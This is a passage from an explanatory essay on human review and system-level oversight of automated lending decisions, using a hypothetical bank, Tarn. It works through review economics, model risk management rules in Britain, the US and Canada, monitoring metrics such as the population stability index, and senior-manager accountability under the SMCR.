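Tarn's referral band is compatible with this answer, since every applicant goes through the same model and the PD only determines who gets a second look. But the EBA's reasoning shows a weakness in any tier based on PD, because whether anyone checks the model depends on the model's own estimate. The nurse's false default raised her PD to 10%, which kept her file from reaching Maya.

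Several duties apply regardless of the size of the loan. According to the EBA, how explainable a model must be depends on its direct impact on customers and on the bank's critical functions. AFME, a lobby group for banks, agreed in *EBA consultation on draft guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* that consumer protection should treat all consumers equally. The right to human intervention in the Consumer Credit Directive is the same for all amounts up to the directive's €100,000 limit. A European bank can therefore automate small loans as long as small borrowers keep the same rights.

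### The Mills Review's five human roles

In *The Mills Review*, Sheldon Mills (2026) expects firms to match their controls to the risk, automating routine work whose effects they can easily undo and keeping tighter control where an action involves a lot of money or significantly affects a customer. The FCA's board had asked him to study how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. He received 140 written submissions and reported in July 2026. The review makes recommendations to the FCA but does not impose rules on lenders.

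Mills describes five roles a person can have, ordered by how much the AI does alone. He adapted them from an essay on AI agents published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. According to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, the essay argued that designers should choose a system's level of autonomy deliberately rather than let the system's abilities determine it. The examples in the last column apply the roles to Tarn.

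| Role | Division of work | Example at Tarn |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | A person uses AI as a tool | Maya asks for a summary of a firm's accounts |
| Collaborator | A person and AI plan and act together | Maya and the AI build a cash-flow forecast, revising each other's assumptions |
| Consultant | AI recommends, and a person decides or guides | The system recommends refusing the nurse, and Maya decides |
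| Approver | AI prepares an action, and a person authorises it | The AI prepares a loan offer, and the senior credit officer signs it |
| Observer | AI acts within set limits, and a person monitors results | The system approves cards with a PD below 3% |

Mills puts small-business lending in the consultant role, but his description of that role is ambiguous. In his summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in a later diagram, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The lending example is "AI recommends SME and specialist lending decisions; underwriters guide edge cases", where SME means a small or medium-sized enterprise.

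Suppose Tarn receives 50 business applications a day, ten of them unusual. If the human decides, underwriters must decide all 50. If the human only guides edge cases, underwriters may see just the ten, and the system in effect decides the other 40. For a sole trader among those 40, this choice determines whether the legal safeguards for automated decisions apply. The example doesn't say what counts as an edge case or how large a loan the AI may handle, and a bank would have to settle both before using the idea.

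Mills also distinguishes autonomy from automation. If a bank adds AI to a loan assessment that was already automatic, he thinks autonomy barely changes, because people do the same work as before. Tarn could replace its scorecard with a machine learning model and stay at the same point on his scale, even though Ruth might find it much harder to work out why the model refused someone. The scale helps a bank decide who does what but is a poor guide to the risk of a new model.

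His test of reversibility is also hard to apply to credit. Tarn cannot easily recall £500,000 after the borrower has spent it on a warehouse, which supports careful review before approval. Tarn can reverse a mistaken card refusal the next day, but someone has to notice the mistake first, and by then the nurse may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate. Mills includes the decision whether to lend among those where controls matter most, so his review gives little support to a bank that treats small loans as unimportant.

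He warns that a firm must do more than keep a person "in the loop". It has to specify what the person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record a challenge and how they escalate a case. He adds that oversight can weaken if reviewers have too many cases, lack information or follow the model too readily. The point about caseload is probably the best argument for tiers that doesn't depend on profit, because a bank that sends Maya fewer files can give her longer with each one.

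### When a review pays for itself

A simple calculation shows why banks review large loans more closely. Suppose the system would approve a loan and a person could still stop it. The review breaks even when:

share of reviews that prevent a bad loan = cost of review / (loan × loss given default)

Tarn might spend £40 reviewing a £2,000 personal loan and £1,500 reviewing a £500,000 business loan. This business loan has slightly weaker security than the one secured on property, so Tarn would lose 45% on default.

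| | Personal loan | Business loan |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | £2,000 | £500,000 |
| Loss given default | 80% | 45% |
| Loss if the borrower defaults | £1,600 | £225,000 |
| Cost of review | £40 | £1,500 |
| Break-even rate | 2.5% (1 in 40) | 0.67% (1 in 150) |

The committee's review costs almost 40 times as much as the underwriter's, but it needs to succeed only about a quarter as often.

The PD matters too, because a reviewer cannot prevent more defaults than would have happened. If applicants for the personal loan have a PD of 2%, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only two defaults per 100 applicants, and Tarn would lose money on the reviews. At a PD of 5%, the reviewer would have to identify half of the future defaulters for Tarn to break even, compared with about 13% for the business loan.

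The same reasoning gives the smallest loan worth reviewing:

minimum loan = cost of review / (PD × share of defaulters caught × loss given default)

If Maya catches one future defaulter in five, a £40 review is worthwhile for unsecured loans of £5,000 or more at a PD of 5%, and £12,500 or more at a PD of 2%. These thresholds will fall if AI makes reviews cheaper. At £10 a review, reviewing £2,000 loans would break even if only one review in 160 prevented a default. But the saving would not be real if Maya accepted an AI summary without reading the file.

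This calculation leaves out good loans that the reviewer wrongly refuses. Suppose Maya reviews 100 personal loans at a cost of £4,000 and prevents three defaults, which saves £4,800 and leaves Tarn £800 ahead. If she also refuses six customers who would have repaid, each worth a margin of £140, Tarn loses £840 in margin and ends up £40 worse off. The committee can also refuse good loans. If it prevents one default in 100 loans, Tarn gains £75,000 after the cost of the reviews, but with a margin of £10,000 on each good loan, eight wrongful refusals would more than cancel that gain.

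The simple formula also leaves out the good applicants who would be refused without a reviewer, the customers who give up because a review takes two days, and the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A bank that uses only this formula will therefore tend to review approvals of large loans and neglect refusals of small ones.

### What the amount does not measure

The size of a loan measures what the bank could lose. A £500 loan for a car repair hardly matters to Tarn, but a care worker who is refused one may lose her job because she cannot drive to her patients. A company that wants £500,000 probably has an accountant and can approach several other banks. Tiers based on loan size therefore give the most human attention to the applicants who are best able to look after themselves.

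Tarn has no commercial reason to correct this, because at a margin of 7% it would earn £35 on the £500 loan, and a review costs £40. If society wants a person to look at such loans, either the law has to require it or the bank has to accept a loss on them.

Small mistakes can also add up to a large one. Suppose Tarn makes 100,000 personal loans of £2,000 a year, and a fault in its income data raises the default rate from 2% to 3%. The extra 1,000 defaults cost it £1.6 million, as much as it would lose on seven failed business loans of £500,000. If another fault also leads Tarn to wrongly refuse 1% of the 2,000 people who apply for cards each day, that is about 5,000 people over 250 working days. The credit committee would find neither fault, because it never sees these cases.

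Supporters can answer that a tiered system may include random checks on small decisions. If 1% of automatic decisions were wrong and Tarn read 50 of them each week, it would have a 39% chance of reading at least one wrong decision in the first week and an 87% chance within four weeks. This takes little work, but the reader would still have to recognise the mistake, and someone would have to find the other people it affected. Random checks work best for finding faults in the system and do little for a particular applicant.

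### Other ways to choose which cases people see

A bank could allocate human attention by how uncertain the model's estimate is, whatever the size of the loan. A referral band instead selects applicants close to the cut-off. For example, one applicant might have a long credit history and a PD of 4%, with a true risk almost certainly between 3.5% and 4.5%. Another might have just moved to Britain and have a PD of 2.5%, but her true risk could be anywhere from 1% to 9% because the model was trained on few similar people. Tarn would refer the first applicant and approve the second automatically. An underwriter could learn far more by checking the second applicant's payslips and foreign credit record than by reviewing the first applicant.

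Referring cases to a person when the model is uncertain makes good use of what people can add. Its main weakness is that a model can be confident and wrong. The false default on the nurse's file makes her look like thousands of earlier customers who failed to repay, so the model would not mark her case as uncertain. This approach would also send more young people and recent immigrants into a slower process, because they have short credit records.

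Another option is to give more attention to vulnerable applicants, such as people who are ill, recently bereaved or already in debt. This most directly addresses the unfairness of tiers based on loan amount. But the bank has to know who is vulnerable, and applicants may hide an illness if they fear it will count against them. Health data also face tighter legal restrictions. Extra procedures can also backfire. One respondent told the EBA that disproportionate rules could raise the cost of loans for people at risk of poverty, pensioners and disabled people, or exclude them from credit. The respondent wanted special treatment for lenders with a social purpose. The EBA declined to create a special category but said that banks should apply the guidelines in proportion to the type of credit.

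A bank could also review only refusals, as some lenders partly do already. Abrigo's *How to approach automation in small business lending*, a blog post from a software vendor, describes institutions that investigate exceptions such as missing information only after the system flags an application for refusal, though approvals may still get a final check. Focusing on refusals makes sense because mistaken ones never show up in a bank's loan results.

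Even so, approvals can harm people. The EBA describes creditworthiness assessment as protecting borrowers as well as banks, because it should stop borrowers from taking on debts they cannot afford. If Maya can only turn refusals into approvals, all her mistakes will add risky loans. Tarn expects to lose £76 on an average card application with a PD of 10%. Maya would have to pick out the applicants who are much safer than the model predicts, and she would have little chance of that without information the model lacks.

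Loan size remains a sensible way to choose which approvals to review, because it closely tracks the bank's potential loss. It is a bad way to choose which refusals to review, where signs that the data may be wrong or incomplete are more useful because they point to cases where a person can find new information.

### A tiered policy for Tarn

Tarn could combine these criteria. In the policy below, the system has authority over cards only, so the £500,000 loan goes to the committee even if its PD is 2%. The last column gives the break-even rate for stopping bad loans. It assumes an exposure of £4,500 on a card and business loans of £30,000, £150,000 and £500,000 with a loss given default of 45%.

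| Application | Who decides | Cost of review | Defaults the review must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card, PD below 3%, ample data | System, with random checks afterwards | None per case | – |
| Card, PD 3% to 8%, or very uncertain PD | Underwriter | £40 | 1 in 90 |
| Card, PD above 8%, result depends on one recent or doubtful record | Underwriter, before refusal | £40 | Does not apply |
| Card, PD above 8%, other cases | System, with a right of appeal to Ruth | None unless the applicant appeals | – |
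| Business loan up to £50,000 | Underwriter | £150 | 1 in 90 |
| Business loan from £50,000 to £250,000 | Senior credit officer | £600 | 1 in 113 |
| Business loan above £250,000 | Credit committee | £1,500 | 1 in 150 |

The nurse's first application would still go through in seconds. Maya would decide the second application as she does now. She would also see the third before Tarn refused it, because a single recent default accounts for the high PD.

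A bank concerned only with profit would remove the row for doubtful refusals. Suppose it covers 40 of the 400 daily refusals above the 8% cut-off. At 20 minutes each, the reviews would occupy two underwriters and cost £1,600 a day. If the underwriters found four good customers like the nurse, each worth about £237 to Tarn, it would recover £948, leaving a net loss of about £650. The reviews would still be worthwhile overall if a wrongful refusal cost each of those four people more than about £163.

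## The view that people should supervise the system and not each case

Some bankers and regulators prefer system-level oversight, in which people spend most of their effort on the credit model and very little on individual applications. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on an application can correct one decision, while an analyst who finds a fault in the model can prevent all the later errors it would have caused. Supporters argue that a large lender makes too many decisions for people to review each one, and that some of the worst faults would not show up in a single file.

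### The workload

Suppose Tarn receives 600,000 applications a year across all its products, and a full-time employee works 1,650 hours a year.

| Review policy | Applications read | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application, 20 minutes each | 600,000 | 200,000 | 121 |
| One in ten, 20 minutes each | 60,000 | 20,000 | 12 |
| Every application, 1 minute each | 600,000 | 10,000 | 6 |

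At £40 a review, reviewing every application properly would cost £24 million. A bank that had promised a human review of every application would be tempted to choose the option in the last row. That option repeats Daniel's job on a larger scale and would not count as meaningful involvement.

Tarn can afford to have people read one application in ten, which is roughly how a referral band works. Nobody reads the other 540,000, so Tarn depends on its model for those decisions, however good its underwriters are. A monitoring team of four would work 6,600 hours a year, only about 40 seconds per application, but it could examine the data on all 600,000 together.

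Supporters often add that reviewers tend to follow the machine's recommendation, a claim researchers have tested in experiments. The argument from volume doesn't depend on this claim and would hold even if every underwriter were excellent.

### Patterns that a single file cannot show

Suppose Tarn's model approves 70% of men and 65% of equally creditworthy women. Maya reads about 100 files a week. If half came from women, the model would recommend approving about 35 men and 32 or 33 women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in more than half of all weeks, so she would have no reason to suspect the model. With 300,000 applications a year from each sex, the same gap means 15,000 extra refusals of women, and an analyst could spot it in the first week's data.

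Drift is just as hard to see from one file. A model drifts when conditions no longer match the data analysts used to build it. Suppose many of Tarn's customers work for delivery companies that have begun to cut their hours. Last month's income is now a worse guide to next month's, but each application looks normal and the model still estimates a PD of 2%. If 3% of these customers now default, an underwriter who read 100 of their files could expect only one more default than the model predicted, and it would happen months after she approved the card.

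Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services* reports a similar conclusion from a 2026 global survey, that "traditional manual oversight" is a poor fit for AI in finance, partly because errors become harder to detect as firms automate more decisions. Monitoring teams could face the same difficulty, since they have to detect the same errors.

### Officials' doubts about the human in the loop

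In May 2026, executives from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, questioned human-in-the-loop checks on individual outputs as a way to govern generative AI. Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that the executives suggested retaining overall accountability matters more. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, told the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra that relying on a person to check everything an AI agent does was "unlikely to be realistic", according to Computer Weekly.

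The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report from June, still lists human approval of every decision as one of six common forms of oversight, suited to situations where accuracy matters more than speed. Another form is a right to appeal, for example against a refused loan. For highly autonomous systems, the report describes a "human in command", who decides how much the AI may do and sets its limits. A firm can combine several forms, and the practices are not binding.

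The Bank and the FCA also run an AI Consortium, in which people from banks, technology companies and universities discuss AI in finance. Its members do not speak for the regulators. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), members said in February that keeping a person in the loop may become harder as firms adopt agents. One member expected errors to become hard to detect and thought that firms might have to monitor a system's components in real time, rather than its outputs. Members also discussed circuit breakers, which halt a system under conditions set in advance, but some worried that a kill switch could stop essential services along with the faulty system.

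At the June meeting, according to the Bank of England's minutes, members observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more wargaming, where a firm simulates bad events to see how its systems respond. For instance, Tarn could feed its system a batch of corrupted credit bureau records and count how many good applicants it refused.

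Most of these remarks concern generative AI and agents, so they are only indirect evidence about credit models. The case for system-level oversight is stronger in credit in one respect, because Tarn eventually learns whether each borrower repaid and can check the model's estimates against those results. The Financial Stability Board notes that generative AI sometimes has no verified answer to test against.

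### How a bank supervises a model

Banks already have a procedure for this, model risk management, which regulators in Britain, the United States and Canada describe in similar terms. Suppose Tarn wants to replace its credit card scorecard with a machine learning model.

Tarn starts by entering the model in its inventory, a list of the models it uses. Under *Guideline E-23* (2025) from OSFI, Canada's federal financial regulator, each entry should give at least the model's purpose, owner, developer, origin and risk rating. Unless the model's risk is negligible, the entry should also cover data sources, approved uses, known limitations and the date of the next review. If a credit bureau admits that it has mixed up people's records, Tarn can use the inventory to find every model that relies on the bureau's data.

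Next, Tarn rates the model's risk, a step called tiering. The factors in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) are how much business depends on the model, what the bank uses it for, and how complex and uncertain it is. A model that decides 2,000 card applications a day belongs in the top tier, while one that forecasts help-desk calls belongs near the bottom. A higher rating brings closer review and, under OSFI's guideline, can require a more senior person to approve the model, much as a larger loan does.

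Both regulators define model risk mainly as financial harm, so a bank could give too low a rating to a model that wrongly refuses small borrowers. OSFI reduces this danger by including the effect on customers among its rating factors. Ratings can also be too high. Members of the AI Consortium said that firms often classify generative AI systems as high risk under the British rules, and if every system is in the top tier, staff can no longer use the tiers to decide which systems need the most attention.

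Independent validators then question the model's design and assumptions and test its predictions against what borrowers did. The Federal Reserve looks for "effective challenge", which requires expertise, independence and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. If Tarn's head of card sales can ignore the validators, they lack that standing.

Validation can stop a bank from launching a model. The Financial Stability Board describes a large international bank that developed a machine learning model for its trading business. Tests showed that the model did not consistently outperform the existing one and that its training data did not represent the conditions in which it would be used, so the bank kept the old model.

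A senior manager or committee then decides whether Tarn may use the model, and for what. OSFI allows a bank to approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank compensates for them or justifies accepting them. Tarn might approve the model for cards of up to £5,000 but send anyone with less than a year of credit history to an underwriter, because the model's training data included few such people.

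After a model launches, staff compare its results with thresholds. The Financial Stability Board prefers banks to set these thresholds before they see any results. Otherwise, a manager who sees defaults rise can usually find a reason to accept the higher level. The Board also recommends that staff who did not design the model do the monitoring.

Models that keep relearning from new data need more frequent tests, because the version the validators examined may no longer be in use. British rules require banks to rerun performance tests on such models. In WatersTechnology's *BoE model risk rule may drive real-time monitoring of AI*, Karolos Korkas of the bank Nomura said firms "might just need to move into more real-time monitoring".

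If results cross a threshold, Tarn can limit the model while its analysts repair it. It could add one percentage point to every PD, restrict the model to safer applicants or send more cases to Maya. These limits also harm some applicants. For example, adding a percentage point raises a PD of 7.5% to 8.5%, so an applicant whose case Maya would have reviewed is automatically refused.

As a last resort, Tarn can switch the model off. OSFI expects banks to have a plan for a model's failure and to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback. Tarn could return to its old scorecard, but it would have to maintain it in the meantime, because a scorecard that nobody has recalibrated for three years might perform worse than the faulty model.

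### The rules in three countries

The procedure is similar in the three countries, but the rules behind it differ in reach and force.

| | Britain | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | May 2024 | April 2026 | May 2027 |
| Main scope | Firms with approval to calculate capital using their own models | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | All federally regulated financial institutions |
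| Generative AI | Not excluded | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Force | Supervisory expectations | Not enforceable | Supervisory expectations |

The Prudential Regulation Authority, the regulator responsible for the safety of banks, set out the British rules in its statement *SS1/23* (2023). The statement's five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to reduce model risk. They apply to models from outside suppliers as well as a bank's own, and a senior manager must take responsibility for the whole framework.

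According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), the statement applies only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, the financial cushion they must hold against losses. If Tarn uses the regulator's standard formulas instead, the statement does not apply to it, even though its card model may decide as many applications as a larger bank's.

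American regulators have relaxed their approach. Their 2011 guidance (SR 11-7) was the main reference for banks' model risk teams for 15 years. Its April 2026 replacement keeps most of its ideas, but supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from the new guidance. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to illegal or unsafe practices. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agency also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and planned, with the other agencies, to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

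The new guidance also excludes simple rules that are not based on statistical or economic theory. A rule at Tarn that refused everyone below a minimum income would not count as a model, so Tarn's validators might never examine it. The ICO's draft guidance may leave a similar gap in British data protection law.

Canada has moved in the opposite direction. Its new guideline replaces one from 2017 that covered only deposit-taking institutions (Austin and Ariganello, 2026, *Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions New E-23 Model Risk Management*). The new guideline will also cover insurers and refers repeatedly to AI models that learn or act by themselves.

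Written rules do not guarantee good supervision. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (*The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to *The PRA's AI roundtable*, by the consultancy Jaywing, the regulator had found that banks did not apply several core expectations consistently, particularly to opaque and fast-changing AI models. Firms told the Bank of England (2026) at later meetings that they supported the regulatory framework because it gave them room to innovate, which is weak evidence that the framework catches faults.

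### What the measures miss

Tarn's monitoring team would probably track calibration, approval rates by group, override rates and changes in the applicant mix, but any of these can look normal while something is wrong.

To check calibration, the team compares predicted defaults with actual ones. If Tarn has 10,000 customers with a PD of 2%, it should expect about 200 defaults, and the number would rarely fall outside 170 to 230 by chance. If 260 customers default, the model is underestimating the risk. But this evidence arrives late, and it leaves out everyone Tarn refused. Errors can also cancel out. If half of the customers are employees with a true default rate of 1% and half are self-employed people with a rate of 3%, Tarn will see about 200 defaults, as expected, even though the model misjudges both groups.

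Approval rates by sex, age or ethnicity are available much sooner, but they don't prove whether the model is fair. A gap between groups may reflect differences in income or debt, and a model could approve 65% of each group but pick the wrong 65% in one of them. Tarn may also lack the data to compare groups, particularly for ethnicity, which British data protection law treats as sensitive.

If the override rate rises from 5% to 20% of reviewed cases in a month, the underwriters may have noticed a problem with the model, or Tarn may have hired three cautious recruits. Someone would have to read the files to find out. OSFI lists excessive overrides as a possible reason to retire a model. For AI agents, the Financial Stability Board also recommends investigating when people always agree, because they may be approving recommendations without thinking. At Tarn, the override rate covers only the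 300 card applications a day that reach an underwriter, not the other 1,700.

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to notice changes in their applicants before anyone has had time to default. It compares the current spread of scores with the spread in an earlier sample:

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

For each score band, e is the expected share of applicants, from the earlier sample, and a is the actual share now. Suppose Tarn sorts its personal loan applicants into three bands.

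| Band | Expected share (e) | Actual share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | 0.0405 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.0405 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

A common rule of thumb is that a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 signals a major change. Tarn's PSI is about 0.08, so it would do nothing under this rule. But if Tarn automatically refuses applicants in the high-risk band, its refusals have risen by half, from 20% of applicants to 30%. The PSI would be the same if the shares had moved the other way and applicants had become safer. It also doesn't measure whether scores still predict repayment. The delivery workers with shorter hours would have the same scores as before, so the PSI would not change.

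### The wronged applicant in a healthy portfolio

None of these measures would lead Tarn to the nurse whose file contains someone else's default. Critics of system-level oversight argue that a bank can have excellent overall results and still wrong people like her every day. The PSI, for example, would barely change because of such errors. Suppose, as before, that 40 of the 2,000 card applicants Tarn automatically refuses each week have errors in their files. If the bureau has always made mistakes at this rate, they are in the earlier sample too and do not affect the PSI. Even if the mistakes all began this week, moving 40 of Tarn's 10,000 weekly applicants from automatic approval to automatic refusal would raise the PSI by only about 0.0001.

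Supporters reply that a lender can allow appeals and check a sample of decisions without going back to reviewing every case. Lenders in Britain and the EU have little choice about appeals, because the law treats decisions as solely automated if people supervise only the system, and it generally lets applicants contest such decisions.

Reviewing a random sample can reveal mistakes that nobody has complained about. An underwriter who spent about 33 hours a week reading 100 randomly chosen refusals might find, on average, two of the 40 mistaken ones. Ruth might find four more if one in ten of the 40 wrongly refused applicants appealed.

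The other 34 depend on what Tarn does next. If Ruth's cases show that the bureau matched records by name and postcode alone, an analyst on the monitoring team can search a year of refusals for defaults where the date of birth does not match the applicant's, which case reviewers cannot do. The search would probably pay for itself. If all 40 people were as creditworthy as the nurse, Tarn would be losing about £470,000 a year in profit by refusing them. But this loss does not appear in Tarn's loan results, so nobody is likely to order the search unless the monitoring team sees the results of Ruth's appeals.

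## The view that existing rules already make senior managers answerable

Somebody at Tarn should have made sure that the monitoring team saw the results of Ruth's appeals. Britain's financial regulators think the SMCR already lets them identify that person and, if the failure was serious enough, impose a penalty. In their view, the same executives still answer for a lender's lending after it replaces its scorecard with a machine learning model. David Geale, who is responsible for payments and digital finance at the FCA, told MPs that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence".

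### Roles, statements and conduct rules

The SMCR centres on people in defined top jobs, which the regulators call senior management functions (SMFs) and number. The chief executive is SMF1, the chief risk officer is SMF4 and the chief operations officer is SMF24. A bank generally needs a regulator's approval before appointing someone to one of these jobs.

Every senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business they manage. The bank also combines these statements into a map, so that a regulator can see who does what and whether any area has no one responsible for it. Some tasks, known as prescribed responsibilities, must go to a senior manager. A bank that uses AI also has to work out which senior managers are responsible for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard describes this as one of the first questions in applying the SMCR.

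Below the senior managers, the Certification Regime covers staff who could significantly harm the firm or its customers. The bank itself checks every year that they are fit for their jobs. At Tarn, these staff might include the senior credit officer. The FCA has a certified role for people who approve trading algorithms, but no equivalent for people who approve credit models.

Conduct rules require almost everyone who works at a bank to act with integrity and with due skill, care and diligence. Senior managers must also take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. They may delegate only to suitable people, whom they must supervise, and they must disclose anything the regulators would reasonably expect to know. In 2023 the PRA used these rules to fine a former executive of the bank TSB over a failed IT project.

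### What the regulator must prove

Senior managers also have a statutory duty of responsibility, which applies when the bank itself breaks a rule. To penalise a manager under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the FCA has to prove that:

1. the person was a senior manager at the time;
2. the bank broke a regulatory requirement;
3. the manager was responsible for managing the activity in which the breach occurred; and
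4. the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach or stop it continuing.

The PRA has a matching power. Parliament's first version of the duty, in 2013, required managers to prove that they had taken reasonable steps. Parliament changed this in 2016, and the burden of proof now falls on the regulator.

Suppose that in March, Tarn's credit bureau starts matching records by name and postcode alone. As a result, Tarn wrongly refuses 40 people a week. Four of them appeal, and Ruth reverses all four decisions. She reports the problem to the operations department, which logs it as a supplier fault. Nobody searches the other refusals for 26 weeks, by which time Tarn has wrongly refused 1,040 people.

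The FCA could easily show from its own records who was a senior manager. Proving a breach would be harder, because a bank does not break a rule every time it refuses a good applicant. The FCA would have to argue that Tarn broke a broader requirement by leaving a known fault alone for months. *The FCA's approach to AI*, by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, lists parts of the rulebook that could apply, including the parts on organisation, risk controls and outsourcing.

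The duty concerns requirements under financial services law, so a breach of data protection law alone would not make a manager liable under it. If Tarn had denied applicants the appeal that Article 22C guarantees, the ICO could fine the bank, but the FCA could penalise a manager under the duty only if the same conduct also broke a financial services rule.

To show who was responsible, the FCA would start with the statements of responsibilities. It would also look at minutes, emails and organisation charts to see who ran the activity in practice, so a manager cannot escape the duty by having a narrowly worded statement.

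The last question is what the manager should have done and when. If a competent manager would have spotted the pattern and ordered a search within four weeks, Tarn would still have wrongly refused 160 people, so the FCA's case would be about the other 880.

A manager found at fault can face a fine with no upper limit, a suspension of up to two years or restrictions on future work. The bank may not pay the fine for the manager. The FCA can also ban someone from the industry if it decides they are unfit to work in it. The manager can challenge any of these decisions before an independent tribunal.

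### How regulators judge reasonable steps

The regulators compare the manager with a competent person in the same job at the same time, and they are not supposed to use hindsight. The PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), a policy statement on reforms to the SMCR, confirms that the PRA considers how long the manager had been in the role and how much time they had to act. The FCA's guidance adds many other factors, and the table applies some of them to Tarn's chief risk officer.

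| Factor | Would help her | Would hurt her |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the role | She started in August | She had been in post for three years |
| Knowledge of the problem | She asked for appeal results, but staff withheld them | Her monthly papers included Ruth's figures |
| Delegation | She gave monitoring to an experienced analyst and reviewed the work | She gave it to a team with no access to appeals |
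| Collective decisions | She read the papers and questioned the model committee | She voted without reading them |
| Understanding | She had independent validators test the model and explain its weaknesses | She approved a model whose limits nobody had explained to her |
| Response | She ordered a search when reversals rose | She waited for the bureau to reply |

Geale's remark fits the factor on understanding. Under its guidance, the FCA considers whether managers who are not experts sought an adequate explanation and, where appropriate, an independent opinion, and whether they kept an appropriate level of understanding of anything they delegated. If a manager didn't understand the model and never asked about it, the FCA can therefore use this as evidence against her.

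To win a case against a senior manager, the FCA must prove that she failed to take reasonable steps. Showing that she did not understand a model is not enough on its own. A chief risk officer who could not explain the mathematics, but who commissioned good tests, read the results and acted on them, would have a strong defence.

### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty makes it easier for the FCA to show that a retail lender broke a rule. Since July 2023 it has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help customers pursue their financial objectives. They must also monitor their customers' outcomes and respond to any problems they find.

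The Duty gives the FCA a reason to ask why Tarn kept refusing people because of other people's defaults after Ruth had reported the fault, since by then the harm was foreseeable. It does not oblige Tarn to lend to anyone. In its guidance on the Duty, the FCA also warns firms about algorithms that embed or amplify bias and so produce systematically worse results for some groups. An analyst who found that Tarn's model approved fewer women than equally creditworthy men would have found a possible breach as well as a flaw in the model.

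Where the Duty applies, the conduct rules also require senior managers and other staff to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers", as quoted by Addleshaw Goddard. The FCA could therefore use the Duty against the bank, against a senior manager under the duty of responsibility, or against an individual under the conduct rules.

Loans to companies generally fall outside the Consumer Duty. A fault affecting Tarn's £500,000 business loans might cost the bank far more than one affecting its cards, but the FCA would have fewer rules it could use to hold a manager responsible for the harm to customers.

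### Who would answer for Tarn's model

At least four executives had some part in the bureau fault. Responsibility for model risk is a fifth role, which could belong to one of them or to someone else.

| Executive | Main responsibility | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive (SMF1) | Running the bank and dividing up responsibilities | Left nobody in charge of wrongful refusals |
| Chief risk officer (SMF4) | Risk limits and independent monitoring | Approved a monitoring plan that ignored appeals |
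| Chief operations officer (SMF24) | Technology, data feeds and suppliers | Let staff treat the fault as a routine supplier problem |
| Head of lending (usually SMF6 or SMF18) | Products, cut-offs and lending results | Never asked why good applicants were being refused |
| Person responsible for model risk | Rules for approving, testing and retiring models | Did not require checks on the bureau's data |

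The senior manager role that a head of lending holds depends on the size of the bank. SMF6 is for heads of key business areas with at least £10 billion of assets. At a smaller bank such as Tarn, the head of lending would more likely hold SMF18, which covers anyone with overall responsibility for an activity for which no other senior manager is responsible. An executive who sits on the board might hold a director's role instead.

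Responsibility for model risk is less certain. Many banks covered by the PRA's 2023 statement on model risk would make the chief risk officer responsible, but Tarn doesn't have to name anyone under that statement if it uses the standard capital formulas.

Even if a bank has named someone, that person is not responsible for every decision a model makes. The head of model risk might require an annual check of all data sources, while the head of lending decides to use the bureau and the operations department connects the bureau's data. If the chief risk officer both ran the credit model and judged whether it worked, she would be checking her own decisions. Tarn therefore has a good reason to make the head of lending responsible for the model's use and the chief risk officer responsible for challenging it.

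Addleshaw Goddard expects attention at many firms to fall on the chief operations officer, because that person normally runs technology systems. This makes more sense for a chatbot that stops working than for a credit model, whose results depend heavily on a cut-off the head of lending chooses. If Tarn refused too many people because the cut-off was too low, the chief operations officer could reasonably say the software had worked as intended.

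Both executives could be right about their own part of the bureau fault. The chief operations officer knew the data feed was faulty but not how many people Tarn had refused because of it. The head of lending, who knew the number of refusals, didn't know the records were wrong. Ruth knew her four applicants a week were good customers, but she had no authority over the data or the model.

The regulators can hold several managers responsible for parts of the same breach, and the FCA would judge each by the steps he or she could have taken. A committee's approval doesn't protect its members, because a manager who joins a collective decision must still take reasonable care over it. If the responsibilities map had a gap, the regulators would probably turn to the chief executive, who should have made sure someone filled it.

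Tarn could prevent much of this confusion by making each manager's statement more precise. The head of lending's statement might cover "all credit decisions, including automated refusals and the results of appeals". The chief risk officer's might cover independent checks on the model and its data, and the chief operations officer's might cover the contract with the bureau. Ruth would then know whom to tell about a problem, and that person would find it hard to pass it on.

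### Why the FCA does not want a separate AI role

The FCA and PRA told the Treasury Committee that firms do not need a new senior management function for AI. Their position makes most sense in a business like lending, where an executive already controls the decisions that the model carries out. If Tarn appointed a head of AI to answer for the credit model, the head of lending could choose an aggressive cut-off, take credit for the growth and blame the head of AI for the defaults. The bank would also have to decide whether a simple scorecard counted as AI, even though it does the same job as a machine learning model.

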